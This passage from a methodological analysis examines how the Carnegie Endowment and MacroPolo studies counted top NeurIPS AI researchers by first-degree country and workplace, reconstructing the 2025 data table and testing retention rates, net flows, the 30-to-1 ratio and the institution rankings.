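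If the place-of-work shares differ between all authors and traced authors, weighting can correct the difference. For example, if 38% of all authors worked in China, against 40.6% of traced authors, each traced author in China would get a weight slightly below 1, so that together they made up 38% of the total. Traced authors in undercounted countries would get a weight above 1. This would correct the place-of-work shares exactly, but it would correct the origin shares only if traced and untraced authors who work in the same country have similar backgrounds, which nobody can check without finding the missing degrees.

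A researcher could also combine the old and new methods by drawing 300 of the 15,397 missing authors at random and looking them up by hand, as MacroPolo did. That would measure China's share among the missing authors to within about 6 percentage points, which is rough but would reveal a very large difference between the missing authors and the rest. It would also take much less work than MacroPolo did for 867 people.

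### People and authorships

The change of method also altered how much prolific authors count. MacroPolo sampled papers, so someone with several accepted papers had several chances of selection. In 2022 it drew 7% of the papers, which gave an author with one paper a 7% chance of entering the sample, an author with three about 20%, and an author with ten about 51%. Carnegie appears to have used a list of distinct authors, which gives each person one place however many papers they had.

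In effect, the older method measures shares of authorships, where one authorship is one person's name on one paper. For example, if country A had 100 authors with one paper each and country B had 50 authors with two papers each, both would have 100 authorships. A random draw of papers would on average give them equal shares, but country A would make up two thirds of a list of people.

MacroPolo could have corrected for this by weighting each author by 1 divided by their number of accepted papers, but its methodology describes no such step. Without this correction, the sample leans towards senior people, because the head of a large laboratory is often the last author on many of its papers.

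The change of method probably had little effect on the national shares. Suppose that authors in the United States averaged 1.3 accepted papers each in 2022, authors in China 1.2, and everyone else 1.25. An American share of 46% of authorships would then become 44.5% of people, and a Chinese share of 27% would become 28.3%. The change of method alone would have moved the gap by almost 3 points in China's favor, but the gap moved by almost 26 points between the two editions. If authors in China were more prolific, the effect would favor the United States.

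All this assumes that the 25,677 authors counted for 2025 are distinct people. The Carnegie Endowment study calls them "total authors", which could also mean authorships, with a person who wrote three papers counted three times. Average team size is one way to check. If the figure counts authorships, the 5,823 papers had an average of 4.4 authors each. MacroPolo's samples averaged 3.9 in 2019 and 4.7 in 2022, so teams would have become smaller after 2022, reversing the earlier increase.

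At the 2022 average number of authors per paper, the 2025 papers would have about 27,100 authorships. If teams kept growing at the same pace, the total would be nearly 32,000. Both estimates are above 25,677, as expected if Carnegie counted each person once. This evidence is weak, because the 2022 average comes from only 186 papers and a few very large teams could have raised it. But the study also used OpenReview profiles, which belong to individual people, and it reports its results as numbers of researchers. The 25,677 figure is therefore most likely a count of distinct people.

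### A conflict over the size of the 2022 sample

One reported number does not fit MacroPolo's account of its sample. Herald Economy reports that 1,460 researchers in the 2022 data, or 46.3%, had a Chinese first degree, which implies a total of about 3,150 researchers. MacroPolo's sample had 867 authors, and 46.3% of that is about 400. Adding all 955 oral-paper authors would still leave the total far below 3,150.

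The number does not look like a simple misprint, because it is consistent with another of Carnegie's figures. Ma and Yang report that in 2022 there were 46 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for every American-educated researcher in China. According to Herald Economy, 464 of the 1,460 (31.8%) worked in the United States. If ten American-educated researchers worked in China, the ratio is 46 to 1. In a complete sample of 867, about 128 Chinese-educated researchers would have worked in the United States, and no whole number of American-educated researchers in China would give a ratio of 46 to 1. Three would make it 43 to 1, and two would make it 64 to 1.

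Ma and Yang may have rebuilt the 2022 figures from OpenReview profiles so that both years would use the same kind of data. A rebuilt set of 3,150 people would be roughly a quarter of that year's authors. Or MacroPolo may have collected more records than it described. Ma and Yang call the earlier sample "much smaller", which fits 3,150 almost as well as 867, but they also call it random, which a set of traced profiles would not be.

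The answer affects which kind of error matters for 2022. If the baseline comes from the 867 authors, its main weakness is a margin of error of up to 7 points. If it comes from 3,150 traced profiles, the margin would be below 2 points for a random sample of that size, but the 2022 figures would have a coverage problem because about three quarters of the authors would be missing.

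## How education and employer were recorded

For each author in the 2022 sample, MacroPolo recorded six items:

1. the university and country of the first degree
2. the university and country of graduate school
3. the current institution, and the country where the person works
4. the country where that institution has its headquarters
5. whether the person is currently a graduate student
6. whether the institution is academic or private

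Carnegie's researchers found this information on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. The headline results use only the first of the six items, which gives an AI researcher's origin, and the country in the third, which gives the place of work.

### Rules for doubtful cases

For graduate school, MacroPolo recorded only the highest degree that a person had earned or was working towards. It therefore counted someone with a master's from Tsinghua who is now a doctoral student at Stanford as attending graduate school in the United States. When a paper listed several affiliations for an author, MacroPolo used the one that matched the author's email address on the paper.

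Under these rules, a researcher at the US office of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, is recorded as working in the United States, with China as the headquarters country. Kaiming He, during his years at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, would have been recorded as working in China, with the United States as the headquarters country. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), an analysis of the 2019 edition, used headquarters to show who works at US institutions and physical location to show where Chinese graduates had gone. A Tsinghua graduate at Microsoft in Beijing would therefore have counted towards the United States in the first chart and towards China in the second.

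MacroPolo also counted Hong Kong as part of China and listed Taiwan separately. If Carnegie kept this rule, it could affect whether China or the United States ranks first in 2025. China leads by only 660 people, so mainland China alone would be behind the United States if more than 660 of China's 4,174 traced authors, or about one in six, work in Hong Kong. Hong Kong's universities publish a lot of machine learning research, but Ma and Yang's takeaways do not give separate figures for Hong Kong and the mainland.

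MacroPolo listed the United Kingdom separately from Europe, whereas Ma and Yang call Oxford a European institution. Their 60% retention rate for Europe may or may not include the UK. If it doesn't, a graduate of a French university who works at Google DeepMind in London would count as having left Europe.

### One career under the 2022 rules

Lin, a hypothetical researcher, has a first degree from Tsinghua and is halfway through a doctorate at Stanford. She did the work for a NeurIPS paper during a six-month internship at Tencent in Shenzhen, then went back to California. The paper lists both Stanford and Tencent as her affiliations. The affiliation MacroPolo would have recorded depends on which email address she put on the paper.

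| Item | With her Stanford email | With her Tencent email |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | Tsinghua, China | Tsinghua, China |
| Graduate school | Stanford, United States | Stanford, United States |
| Current institution and country | Stanford, United States | Tencent, China |
| Headquarters country | United States | China |
| Graduate student | Yes | Yes |
| Type of institution | Academic | Private |

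Lin is counted as a Chinese graduate who left for the United States if her Stanford address is used, but as one who stayed in China if her Tencent address is used. The Tencent address would therefore raise China's retention rate, even though she lives in California and has years of her doctorate left.

Internships like this are common in machine learning, but most interns probably stay in the country where they study. If Lin had gone to Google in California, her email could have changed her recorded institution and its type, but not her country of work. The email rule therefore probably has little effect on the national shares. It matters more when comparing universities with companies, because an intern can be both a graduate student and a private-sector researcher. Kaiming He, the computer scientist in the earlier example, is a similar case. He now has a tenured post at MIT and is also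 a distinguished scientist at Google DeepMind, 凤凰网 reports. Both jobs are in the United States, but his choice of email alone would determine whether he counts as an academic.

The rule also fails when a paper gives no useful email address for an author. Some authors use a personal Gmail account, and many papers print an email only for the lead author. MacroPolo's methodology doesn't cover either case.

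Lin's other entries seem clearer, though small changes to her history would make them uncertain. Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Michigan long ran a joint program in which students could earn a bachelor's degree from each. If Lin had earned both degrees, her origin could be either country, and MacroPolo gives no rule for choosing. If she left her doctorate to join a start-up, the graduate-school rule would no longer cover Stanford, since she would be neither a graduate nor a student there. The rules also don't cover an author who is still an undergraduate, because the rule that counts a degree in progress applies to graduate school and the student item covers only graduate students.

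The last item has only two types of institution, academia and the private sector, so it is unclear where MacroPolo put government laboratories and nonprofit institutes, some of which publish many papers at NeurIPS.

### What an OpenReview profile can supply

Ma and Yang write that they kept MacroPolo's methodology, but they took the 2025 career histories from OpenReview profiles. Each entry in a history has an institution, a position, a start and an end, according to *Fields*, a page of OpenReview's technical documentation.

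| 2022 item or rule | What an OpenReview profile has |
|---|---|
| First degree | An entry, if the author added one |
| Graduate school | An entry, if the author added one, with no end date while the degree is under way |
| Current institution and country | At least one position, which OpenReview requires |
| Headquarters country | No separate field |
| Student status | No separate field, but usually clear from the position |
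| Academic or private | No separate field, but often clear from the name or web domain |
| Email on the paper settles the affiliation | A preferred email, which may differ from the one on the paper |

Carnegie could therefore apply most of the 2022 rules to OpenReview data, but it would have had to add some information itself. The headline results need only where authors first studied and where they work, but Carnegie kept at least one other item. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), a news-agency report, says the team also looked at where authors received advanced degrees. Neither Ma and Yang's takeaways nor the press reports explain whether Carnegie recorded headquarters or student status, or how it chose between two current jobs.

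Lin's case shows why the last of these matters. Her profile would have an entry for Tsinghua, one for Stanford with no end date, and one for the Tencent internship. OpenReview treats a position without an end date as current, according to *Entering Institutional Data*. If Lin forgot to enter an end date for the internship, her profile would show two current positions in different countries. A program that picks the most recent start date would put her in Shenzhen, while one that uses her preferred email would probably put her at Stanford. Under MacroPolo's original rule, someone would have to open the paper to check her affiliation.

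OpenReview has a field for the institution's country, which is ambiguous for employees of multinational companies. A researcher at Google's Zurich office could reasonably enter either Switzerland or the United States, and entering the United States would record the company's headquarters instead of the researcher's workplace. American companies have large laboratories abroad, including in China, so this mistake would probably add more people to the American total than it removed. If it is common, China's lead is larger than the published one. Independent researchers may have no country recorded, because OpenReview fills in their institution automatically without requesting anything more.

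In other ways OpenReview is a better source than the ones MacroPolo used. It links each submission to its authors' profiles, and each profile's identifier ends in a number that separates people with the same name. Anyone looking up Wei Zhang on LinkedIn has to work out which of many people with that name wrote the paper. LinkedIn also closed its main Chinese service in 2021, which probably made researchers in China harder to trace for the 2022 edition.

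Authors also have a strong reason to list their current job correctly. Under NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025*, the organizers would reject a paper without review if its authors had not updated their profiles with their current affiliations. No such rule covered first degrees, so a mistake in an old entry can remain for years.

People update their profiles, so what a profile shows also depends on when someone reads it. A doctoral student who submitted a paper from Toronto in May 2025 may have joined a company in Shanghai by the following summer and updated the profile. If Carnegie collected the data in 2026 and took the current position, it would have recorded Shanghai in a table labeled 2025. It could avoid this by using the start and end dates to find where each person was at the time of the conference. MacroPolo had the same difficulty in 2022, when it combined current jobs from LinkedIn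 with email addresses from papers written months earlier.

### AI tools and human checks

Stan reported that Carnegie relied on AI coding tools and had people check the results. Carnegie had about twelve times as many people to process as MacroPolo had in its main 2022 sample.

"Coding tools" most likely means assistants that write software. It could also mean that a model read each career history and assigned it to categories, which social scientists call coding. A model that reads histories one at a time will make scattered errors, such as mistaking an exchange semester for a degree. A program written with such an assistant will handle similar records the same way, so one bad rule about blank end dates could misplace hundreds of people. A bad rule is easier to find, though, because even a small check is likely to turn up several examples.

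Neither Ma and Yang's takeaways nor the press reports give an error rate or the number of records that people checked, or describe what happened when a person disagreed with the software. Even a small check would be informative. If someone compared a random sample of 300 of the 10,280 records with the authors' own websites and found no mistakes, the true error rate would very probably be below 1%.

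Like Carnegie's study, *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) depends on sorting many affiliations by country. It started with 5.8 million distinct affiliation texts from a publication database and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assign a country to those that earlier steps had not resolved, requiring answers in a fixed format. It also reports the accuracy of its migration measures, including by ethnicity, and accuracy was higher for groups whose members were more likely to migrate. This suggests that Carnegie should measure errors separately for each country instead of relying on a single error rate for all 10,280 people.

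How much do errors matter? Suppose that the software confuses the United States and China equally often in both directions, with probability *e*. Then

recorded lead = true lead × (1 − 2*e*)

With *e* at 5%, a true Chinese lead of 733 people would appear as 660. Random confusion between the two countries therefore makes a lead look smaller and cannot create one. Errors alone could produce China's lead only if they ran mostly in one direction, with about 330 people who work in the United States recorded under China. That is 8% of everyone recorded under China, and a check of a few hundred records would almost certainly catch it.

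Errors distort the counts of small groups much more. For example, researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States outnumber those with American first degrees who work in China by 30 to 1. About 5,860 of the traced researchers took their first degree in China, and 31% of those, or about 1,820, work abroad. Even if all 1,820 were in the United States, there would be only about 60 people with American first degrees working in China. The other 4,040 or so researchers with Chinese first degrees work in China. If the software recorded an American master's degree as a first degree for just 1% of them, it would create about 40 false cases. Most of the 60 would then be mistakes, and the true ratio would be nearer 90 to 1.

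### First degree as a stand-in for origin

Researchers list their universities on their websites but rarely their citizenship, so the first degree is a practical measure of origin. It is also the right measure of which country's universities trained them, but it works less well as a measure of nationality or birthplace.

The study defines a researcher's origin as the country where they earned their bachelor's degree. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan and emigrated as a teenager, but the study counts her as being of US origin because she took her first degree at Princeton. A Chinese citizen who goes to Michigan for a bachelor's degree is also of US origin. If that person later takes a job in Beijing, the study records an American-trained researcher moving to China, although most people would say the person was going home.

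IANS presents the ratio of 30 to 1 as evidence that China has trouble attracting foreign researchers. Some of the few people on the Chinese side of the ratio are very likely Chinese citizens with American bachelor's degrees, so China may attract even fewer foreigners than the ratio suggests.

MacroPolo sometimes described researchers as foreign based on where they earned their first degree. In 2020 it called 53% of top-tier researchers "immigrants or foreign nationals", meaning that they worked outside the country of their first degree, and it used "foreign nationals" again for 42% of the researchers in the 2022 edition. By this test, an American who earned a first degree at McGill and works at Google in California would be a foreign national. Fei-Fei Li would not count as an immigrant, although she moved from China to the United States, because she did so before college.

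The approximation matters most for questions that depend on citizenship, such as those about visa policy. MacroPolo used its 2019 data to estimate that the United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers if it took away the visas and immigration status of everyone from China who studied or worked there. The estimate counts everyone with a Chinese first degree as vulnerable, including any who had since become American citizens, and leaves out Chinese citizens with American first degrees. These two errors partly offset each other, but it is impossible to tell from the degrees by how much.

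Many more people born in China take first degrees in the United States than the reverse. The share of researchers born in China is therefore probably higher than the 57% who took their first degrees there, and the share born in the United States is probably lower than the 13% who took theirs there.

The first degree also doesn't show what a researcher did between university and the current job. The News International reports that Yang Zhilin, the chief executive of Moonshot AI, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon before returning to China to found the company. His first degree is from Tsinghua, so if he had a paper at NeurIPS, he would count as a Chinese researcher who stayed in China, the same as someone who had never left.

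The retention rate therefore includes both graduates who never left China and those who came back. Its rise since 2022 could come from fewer graduates leaving or from more of them returning. In MacroPolo's 2019 data, 88% of the Chinese researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States stayed there to work, and only 10% went back to China. For 2025, Carnegie could use the graduate schools it recorded to separate those who never left from those who returned.

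### Students and the word "employs"

The study counted students as working in the country where they studied, so it supports only the claim that 41% of the traced authors worked or studied in China. The News International, among others, went further and reported that China "employed 41%" of the world's leading AI researchers.

The loose wording dates from the first edition. In 2020 MacroPolo wrote that American institutions "employ" nearly 60% of top-tier researchers, although according to a note under the chart, the population included current graduate students. Ma and Yang write of Chinese researchers who "end up working in China", which is also too strong for a second-year doctoral student in Beijing, who could still leave.

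There is still some basis for calling universities the employers of their doctoral students. These students do much of the research behind NeurIPS papers, and universities usually pay them something. In Scandinavia and the Netherlands, most have ordinary employment contracts. Where students study also helps predict where they will work later, as MacroPolo's 88% figure suggests for Chinese students in the United States.

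Neither Ma and Yang's takeaways nor the press reports give the share of students in 2025. MacroPolo recorded student status for both earlier editions, and the share in the United States can be estimated from its 2020 analysis. International students made up more than 60% of the top-tier students in the country and nearly 20% of all its top-tier researchers, so students were somewhat under a third of those researchers. MacroPolo also reported that Chinese students were 32% of all the students and "almost half" of the foreign ones. That puts the foreign share of students at about 65% and lowers the estimate to about 30%.

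A rougher estimate is possible for China. In MacroPolo's scenario, sending the Chinese students home from the United States would more than triple the number of top-tier students in China. That means China must have had fewer than half as many students as there were Chinese students in the United States. American institutions had nearly 60% of the researchers and China had 10.6%, so students made up at most about 27% of the researchers in China. This estimate is based on about 70 people in a sample of 675, and China's universities have expanded their AI research enormously since 2019, so it is a poor guide to 2025.

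If students made up the same share of authors in every country, removing them would leave China at 41% and the United States at 34%. The comparison changes only if the shares differ. If 30% of the 3,514 authors in the United States are students, as in 2019, about 2,460 have finished their studies. China would have fewer than that if more than 41% of its 4,174 authors were students. If half were students, for example, China would have 2,087 researchers with jobs, and the United States would be ahead.

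A student share of 41% in China is plausible, because universities top the study's ranking of institutions and the traced group probably over-represents recent graduates. Carnegie could check the figure fairly easily, since most doctoral students list their position on OpenReview as "PhD student".

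## How the records become shares, retention rates and net flows

All the national figures in the Carnegie Endowment study come from a table that counts the 10,280 traced researchers by origin and place of work. Herald Economy published enough of the counts to rebuild a small version of the table.

### A reconstruction of the 2025 table

The table below is a reconstruction, not one that Carnegie published. Each row shows where people took their first degree, and each column shows where they work now. A "~" marks an estimate.

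| First degree in | Work in China | Work in the United States | Work elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,056 | ~1,251 | ~596 | 5,903 |
| United States | ~42 | 1,214 | ~113 | 1,369 |
| Elsewhere | ~76 | ~1,049 | ~1,883 | 3,008 |
| Total | 4,174 | 3,514 | 2,592 | 10,280 |

Herald Economy reports that 5,903 researchers have a Chinese first degree and that 1,847 of them work abroad, which leaves 4,056 working in China. Adding the 118 who came from elsewhere gives 4,174, the reported number of researchers working in the country.

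The newspaper reports 2,300 arrivals in the United States and 155 departures. Subtracting the arrivals from the 3,514 people who work there leaves 1,214 with an American first degree. Adding the 155 who left gives 1,369 people of US origin, or 13.3% of the total, which matches the published share.

The estimates start from Herald Economy's figure that 21.2% of the Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States, which is about 1,251 people, give or take three for rounding. Carnegie's ratio of 30 to 1 implies that 41 or 42 people with American first degrees work in China, and subtraction gives the other cells.

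Even in the United States, people with Chinese first degrees outnumber people with American ones, by about 1,251 to 1,214. The difference is too small to rely on when 60% of the authors are missing, but the two groups are similar in size.

### The formulas

Four numbers are enough to calculate every national statistic except the 30 to 1 ratio. *N* is the number of researchers in the table, *O* is the number who took their first degree in a country (its origin total), *W* is the number who work there, and *S* is the number who did both, whether they stayed or came back.

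| Statistic | Formula | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share by origin | *O* / *N* | 57.4% | 13.3% |
| Share by place of work | *W* / *N* | 40.6% | 34.2% |
| Retention rate | *S* / *O* | 68.7% | 88.7% |
| Arrivals | *W* − *S* | 118 | 2,300 |
| Departures | *O* − *S* | 1,847 | 155 |
| Net gain or loss | *W* − *O* | −1,729 | +2,145 |

A group's percentage depends on the total it is compared with. The roughly 1,251 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States are 21.2% of all researchers with a Chinese first degree, but 35.6% of all researchers working in the United States. Since 2022, the first percentage has fallen and the second has risen.

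Press reports have confused the two. Ma and Yang report a rise of 4 percentage points in the second. IANS described this as an increase in "the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States", which most readers would take to mean that a larger share of China's graduates now go there. The News International wrote that the *number* of such researchers rose by 4 percentage points "last year", but the figure is a share and the comparison covers three years.

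### How China leads and still has a net loss

A country's workforce consists of its own graduates who stayed and people who came from elsewhere. In percentages of all the traced researchers:

share by place of work = share by origin × retention rate + share who came from elsewhere

- China: 57.4% × 68.7% + 1.1% = 40.6%
- United States: 13.3% × 88.7% + 22.4% = 34.2%

China loses almost a third of its graduates among these authors and attracts hardly anyone, but it still has the largest workforce because it has so many graduates. The United States keeps nearly all of its graduates, but without arrivals from other countries it would have less than 12% of the researchers. About 97% of the researchers working in China took their first degree in the country where they work, compared with 35% of those working in the United States.

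A net loss only means that more researchers took their first degree in a country than work there now. China's net loss is compatible with its first place because a country can lose many researchers and still have more than any other.

China's lead depends on its retention rate. If another 330 of its graduates worked in the United States instead of in China, the two countries would be level, and China's retention rate would be 63.1% instead of 68.7%. If the graduates went to third countries instead, 660 more would have to leave for China and the United States to be level, and China's retention rate would be 57.5%.

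The missing authors could change the lead more than the retention rate. If the two countries are actually tied and uneven profile completion hides it, reweighting the table to show a tie lowers China's retention rate only to about 65.5%. This assumes that the missing authors in each place have the same mix of origins as the traced ones.

### Europe, South Korea and India

Herald Economy also gives shares by origin, retention rates and workforce totals for Europe and South Korea, so the same arithmetic works for them. The figures below, except the numbers of people working in each place, come from rounded percentages and could be off by about five people.

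| | First degree there | Stayed | Left | Came from elsewhere | Work there | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | ~658 | ~395 | ~263 | ~311 | 706 | ~+48 |
| South Korea | ~586 | ~452 | ~134 | ~35 | 487 | ~−99 |

Europe had a lower retention rate than South Korea, 60% against 77%, but it had a small net gain while South Korea had a net loss. Europe lost many of its graduates but replaced them with people from elsewhere, while South Korea kept most of its own and attracted few others. Retention rates alone don't show this difference. Ma and Yang conclude that Europe "has continued to falter", but they qualify this by adding that it became slightly more attractive as a place to work.

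The comparison favors Europe because the study treats it as a single place. A graduate of a Paris university who works in Zurich counts as having stayed, while a graduate from Seoul who works in Tokyo counts as having left. The retention rates of individual European countries must therefore be lower than 60% on average. However, Herald Economy lists the United Kingdom separately, with 312 researchers working there, so a move from the continent to London very probably counts as a loss for Europe.

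According to the newspaper, China's net loss is the largest of any country, but that is partly because it has the most graduates to lose. Its net loss is 29% of its origin total, compared with about 17% for South Korea. India's percentage is probably higher than either. About 410 of the traced researchers took their first degree in India, but at most 271 work there, because India ranks below the six leading places of work and the smallest of those, Singapore, has 271. India's net loss must therefore be at least a third of its origin total.

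### "Net gain in 2025" is not a year's migration

Ma and Yang write that the United States "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025". The reconstruction shows that this figure is the 3,514 people working in the United States minus the 1,369 with American first degrees. For China, the same calculation is 4,174 minus 5,903, which gives −1,729. Both counts sort the same people, one by where they work and the other by where they earned their first degree, so the net figures include moves made decades ago as well as those made in 2025.

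For example, someone who graduated from Peking University in 1998 and has taught in California since 2005 counts as an arrival in the United States and a departure from China. As long as she stayed in her job, she would count the same way in every edition of the study for which she had a NeurIPS paper. If 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees had moved from the United States to China during 2025 and 40 had moved the other way, China would have gained 60 people, but Carnegie would still have reported a large net loss, only 60 smaller than before.

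The 100 people returning would move from the "left" group to the "stayed" group. They would not be counted among China's 118 arrivals, because arrivals are people who took their first degree elsewhere. A Chinese program that brought home hundreds of researchers from American universities would therefore raise China's retention rate without changing its number of arrivals.

According to IANS, experts caution that the figures may not yet reflect the effects of recent US visa restrictions and research funding cuts, since many of the researchers probably decided to study or work in America several years ago.

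The net figures also count only the traced authors. The reported net gain of 2,145 for the United States would have been smaller if Carnegie had traced fewer people. If the untraced authors have the same mix of origins and workplaces, the gain among all 25,677 authors would be about 5,400. The net figures are easier to interpret as percentages of the traced authors, which are a gain of 21% for the United States and a loss of 17% for China.

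Every arrival in one place is a departure from another, so net flows worldwide add up to zero. Countries other than the United States and China have a combined net loss of 416. About 1,049 of the 2,300 arrivals in the United States came from these countries, and the rest came from China.

Carnegie could probably estimate real annual migration from the data it already has. A program could search the dated OpenReview histories for people who left a position in one country and began one in another during 2025.

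### The ratio of 30 to 1

Carnegie's "balance of talent flows" between the United States and China is also a comparison of two cells in the table:

flow ratio = Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States / US-origin researchers working in China

The estimates above give a ratio of about 30 to 1 (1,251 divided by 42), compared with 46 to 1 in 2022. Ma and Yang describe this as "largely a one-way flow of talent".

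News reports went further and described the ratio as one of moves between the two countries. IANS reported that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, one "made the reverse move". The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a republished New York Times story, similarly reports that "only one in China made the opposite journey".

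This is defensible if "journey" means going from a first degree in one country to a job in the other. But most readers will probably think of anyone who has moved from the United States to China, and the ratio leaves out many of those people. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, for example, made that move after his American doctorate, but he is excluded because his first degree is Chinese. The ratio therefore cannot show how many researchers have left the United States for China.

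Part of the imbalance also comes from the sizes of the two groups. The table has 4.3 times as many people of Chinese origin as of US origin, so the ratio would be 4.3 to 1 even if both groups were equally likely to work in the other country. About 21% of the Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States, and about 3% of the US-origin researchers work in China, so the first group is about seven times as likely to work in the other country. Multiplying 4.3 by 7 gives the ratio of roughly 30 to 1. The sevenfold difference is a better measure than that ratio of how attractive each country is to the other's graduates.

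The ratio is also imprecise because it depends on a count of only 42 US-origin researchers in China. With ten more it would be 24 to 1, and with ten fewer it would be 39 to 1. Ten is about the margin of error for that count if the traced authors were a random 40% of the total. A few coding mistakes could have the same effect. The traffic is certainly lopsided, but the exact ratio should not be relied on much.

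### The ranking of institutions

The ranking of institutions is a separate calculation, at least under the 2022 rules. MacroPolo used all the accepted papers for it instead of the random sample, which was feasible because a ranking requires only the authors' affiliations, not their career histories.

MacroPolo used a fractional count, in which each paper is worth 1 and the authors share that value equally. Its example is a paper with two authors, one at Tsinghua and one at Stanford, which gives each university 0.5. More generally:

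an institution's score = the sum, over all papers, of (its authors on the paper / all authors on the paper)

If three of a paper's four authors were at Tsinghua and one was at Stanford, Tsinghua would get 0.75 and Stanford 0.25. The scores of all institutions add up to the number of papers.

Counting people instead can rank institutions differently. Suppose one paper has six authors at Peking University and two at Google, and another has two different authors, both at Google. Peking University has six researchers and Google has four, but the fractional count gives Google 1.25 and Peking University 0.75. An institution gains nothing under the fractional count by adding more of its own people to a paper it wrote alone. It gains from every additional paper, so a professor with ten papers can add much more to the score than a student with one. MacroPolo thought the method gave a fair picture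 of an institution's contribution to research, which differs from the number of top researchers who work there.

#### Where researchers work or where they trained

Accounts of the 2025 ranking differ on whether it ranks institutions as workplaces or as producers of AI talent. Ma and Yang call Peking University the top institution "for AI talent", but they also write that KAIST, in South Korea, ranks third "in terms of producing top AI talent". Stan describes it as a ranking of workplaces. Herald Economy refers in a subheading to institutions that produce AI talent, but explains in the article that the ranking uses the affiliations of the papers' authors.

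Its lists of the top ten settle the question.

| Rank | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | Peking University |
| 2 | Tsinghua | Tsinghua |
| 3 | MIT | KAIST |
| 4 | Stanford | Shanghai Jiao Tong |
| 5 | Carnegie Mellon | MIT |
| 6 | Microsoft | Stanford |
| 7 | Meta | Google |
| 8 | Peking University | University of Science and Technology of China |
| 9 | UC Berkeley | Zhejiang University |
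| 10 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |

The ranking counts researchers by their current affiliation, so Google could come seventh in 2025 even though it does not award bachelor's degrees. A KAIST graduate who works at Google counts for Google, and a Seoul National University graduate who is now a doctoral student at KAIST counts for KAIST.

Saying that a university "produces" its affiliated authors is partly right, because many of them are probably doctoral students it is still training. But it would be wrong to conclude that KAIST ranks third in the world by the number of its graduates who become top researchers.

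It is less clear whether Carnegie kept the fractional count. Ma and Yang write that they held to the earlier methodology, which would imply a fractional count over all 5,823 papers. Herald Economy's description fits either that or a simple count of the traced authors at each institution. A simple count would give the ranking the same coverage problem as the national shares, and institutions with large teams would do better than under MacroPolo's method. Carnegie most likely used the fractional count, given its general statement about methodology, but the order of closely ranked institutions could depend on which count it used.

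Under either method, an institution's rank depends on both how much research its country does and how concentrated that research is. Only 487 of the traced researchers work in South Korea, fewer than an eighth of the number in China, yet KAIST ranks above every Chinese university except Peking and Tsinghua. Singapore has 271 researchers and two universities in the top 20. China's 4,174 are spread over many more institutions, and each counts equally toward China's 41% share, whether they work at Peking University or a university far down the list.

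## Whether the 2022 baseline can be compared with 2025

The Carnegie Endowment study compares 2025 with 2022 figures that differ from those MacroPolo published. MacroPolo reported that 42% of top AI researchers worked in the United States in 2022 and 28% in China, an American lead of 14 points. The Carnegie study puts the shares at 46% and 27%, a lead of 19 points, which makes the later reversal look larger.

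### Two sets of figures for 2022

MacroPolo gave the Chinese-origin shares in its text but showed place of work only in charts. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?* (2025), a commentary from a Washington technology-policy think tank, puts the share working in the United States at 59% in 2019 and 42% in 2022, and reports a 17-point rise for China. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024), which draws on interviews with MacroPolo's researchers, gives 28% for China in 2022. The two sources agree on China, since MacroPolo's 2019 figure was 10.6% and a 17-point rise brings it to about 28%.

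The chart readings also match published text. ITIF reports that 38% of the researchers at US institutions in 2022 had a Chinese first degree and 37% had an American one, up from 27% and 31% in 2019. These add up to 75% for 2022 and 58% for 2019, the same totals as in Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World’s Best and Brightest* (2024).

In the table below, MacroPolo's share for India comes from zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, and its shares for South Korea come from Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. The Carnegie columns use counts and percentages from Herald Economy and The Information. A "~" marks a figure calculated from other published numbers.

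| Share of top AI researchers | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie | 2025, Carnegie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Working in China | 10.6% | 28% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Working elsewhere | ~30% | ~30% | ~26.5% | ~25.2% |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 19.8% | 13.3% |
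| First degree in India | – | 5% | 6.2% | 4% |
| First degree in South Korea | 2% | 2% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Chinese-educated share of researchers in the United States | 27% | 38% | ~31.7% | ~35.6% |
| Chinese-educated researchers who work in China (retention) | 34% | – | 56.6% | 68.7% |

The two versions of the 2022 baseline nearly match on how many researchers took their first degree in China. They differ most on the American share of the workforce, on South Korea, and on how many researchers in the United States came from Chinese universities.

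The choice of 2022 baseline affects who appears to have lost ground to China. With Carnegie's baseline, the United States lost 12.2 points and the rest of the world held almost steady. With MacroPolo's, the United States lost 7.8 points and the rest of the world lost almost 5.

### Why the two versions differ

Ma and Yang's takeaways do not mention the difference. Several possible causes fit the numbers badly:

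- Missing records. If Carnegie had dropped people whose workplace nobody could find, the shares of both countries should have gone up, unless the missing people were very unevenly treated. The American share is higher in Carnegie's version, but the Chinese share is slightly lower.
- Students. Leaving out current students could raise the American share if students were less common among authors there. It would also shrink the sample.
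- Regrouped countries. Moving Hong Kong out of China would lower China's share, but it could not add four points to the American one.
- Headquarters. Counting people by their employer's home country would put Microsoft's Beijing staff in the United States, which moves both shares in the right direction. It would not change where anyone took a first degree, so it cannot explain South Korea.

None of these can explain the difference between 867 authors and the roughly 3,150 that Herald Economy's counts imply. South Korea's figures are further evidence of a different dataset. Its 2% share of MacroPolo's sample would be about 17 people, while a 4.8% share would be about 42, and recoding the same records is unlikely to add 25 graduates of Korean universities.

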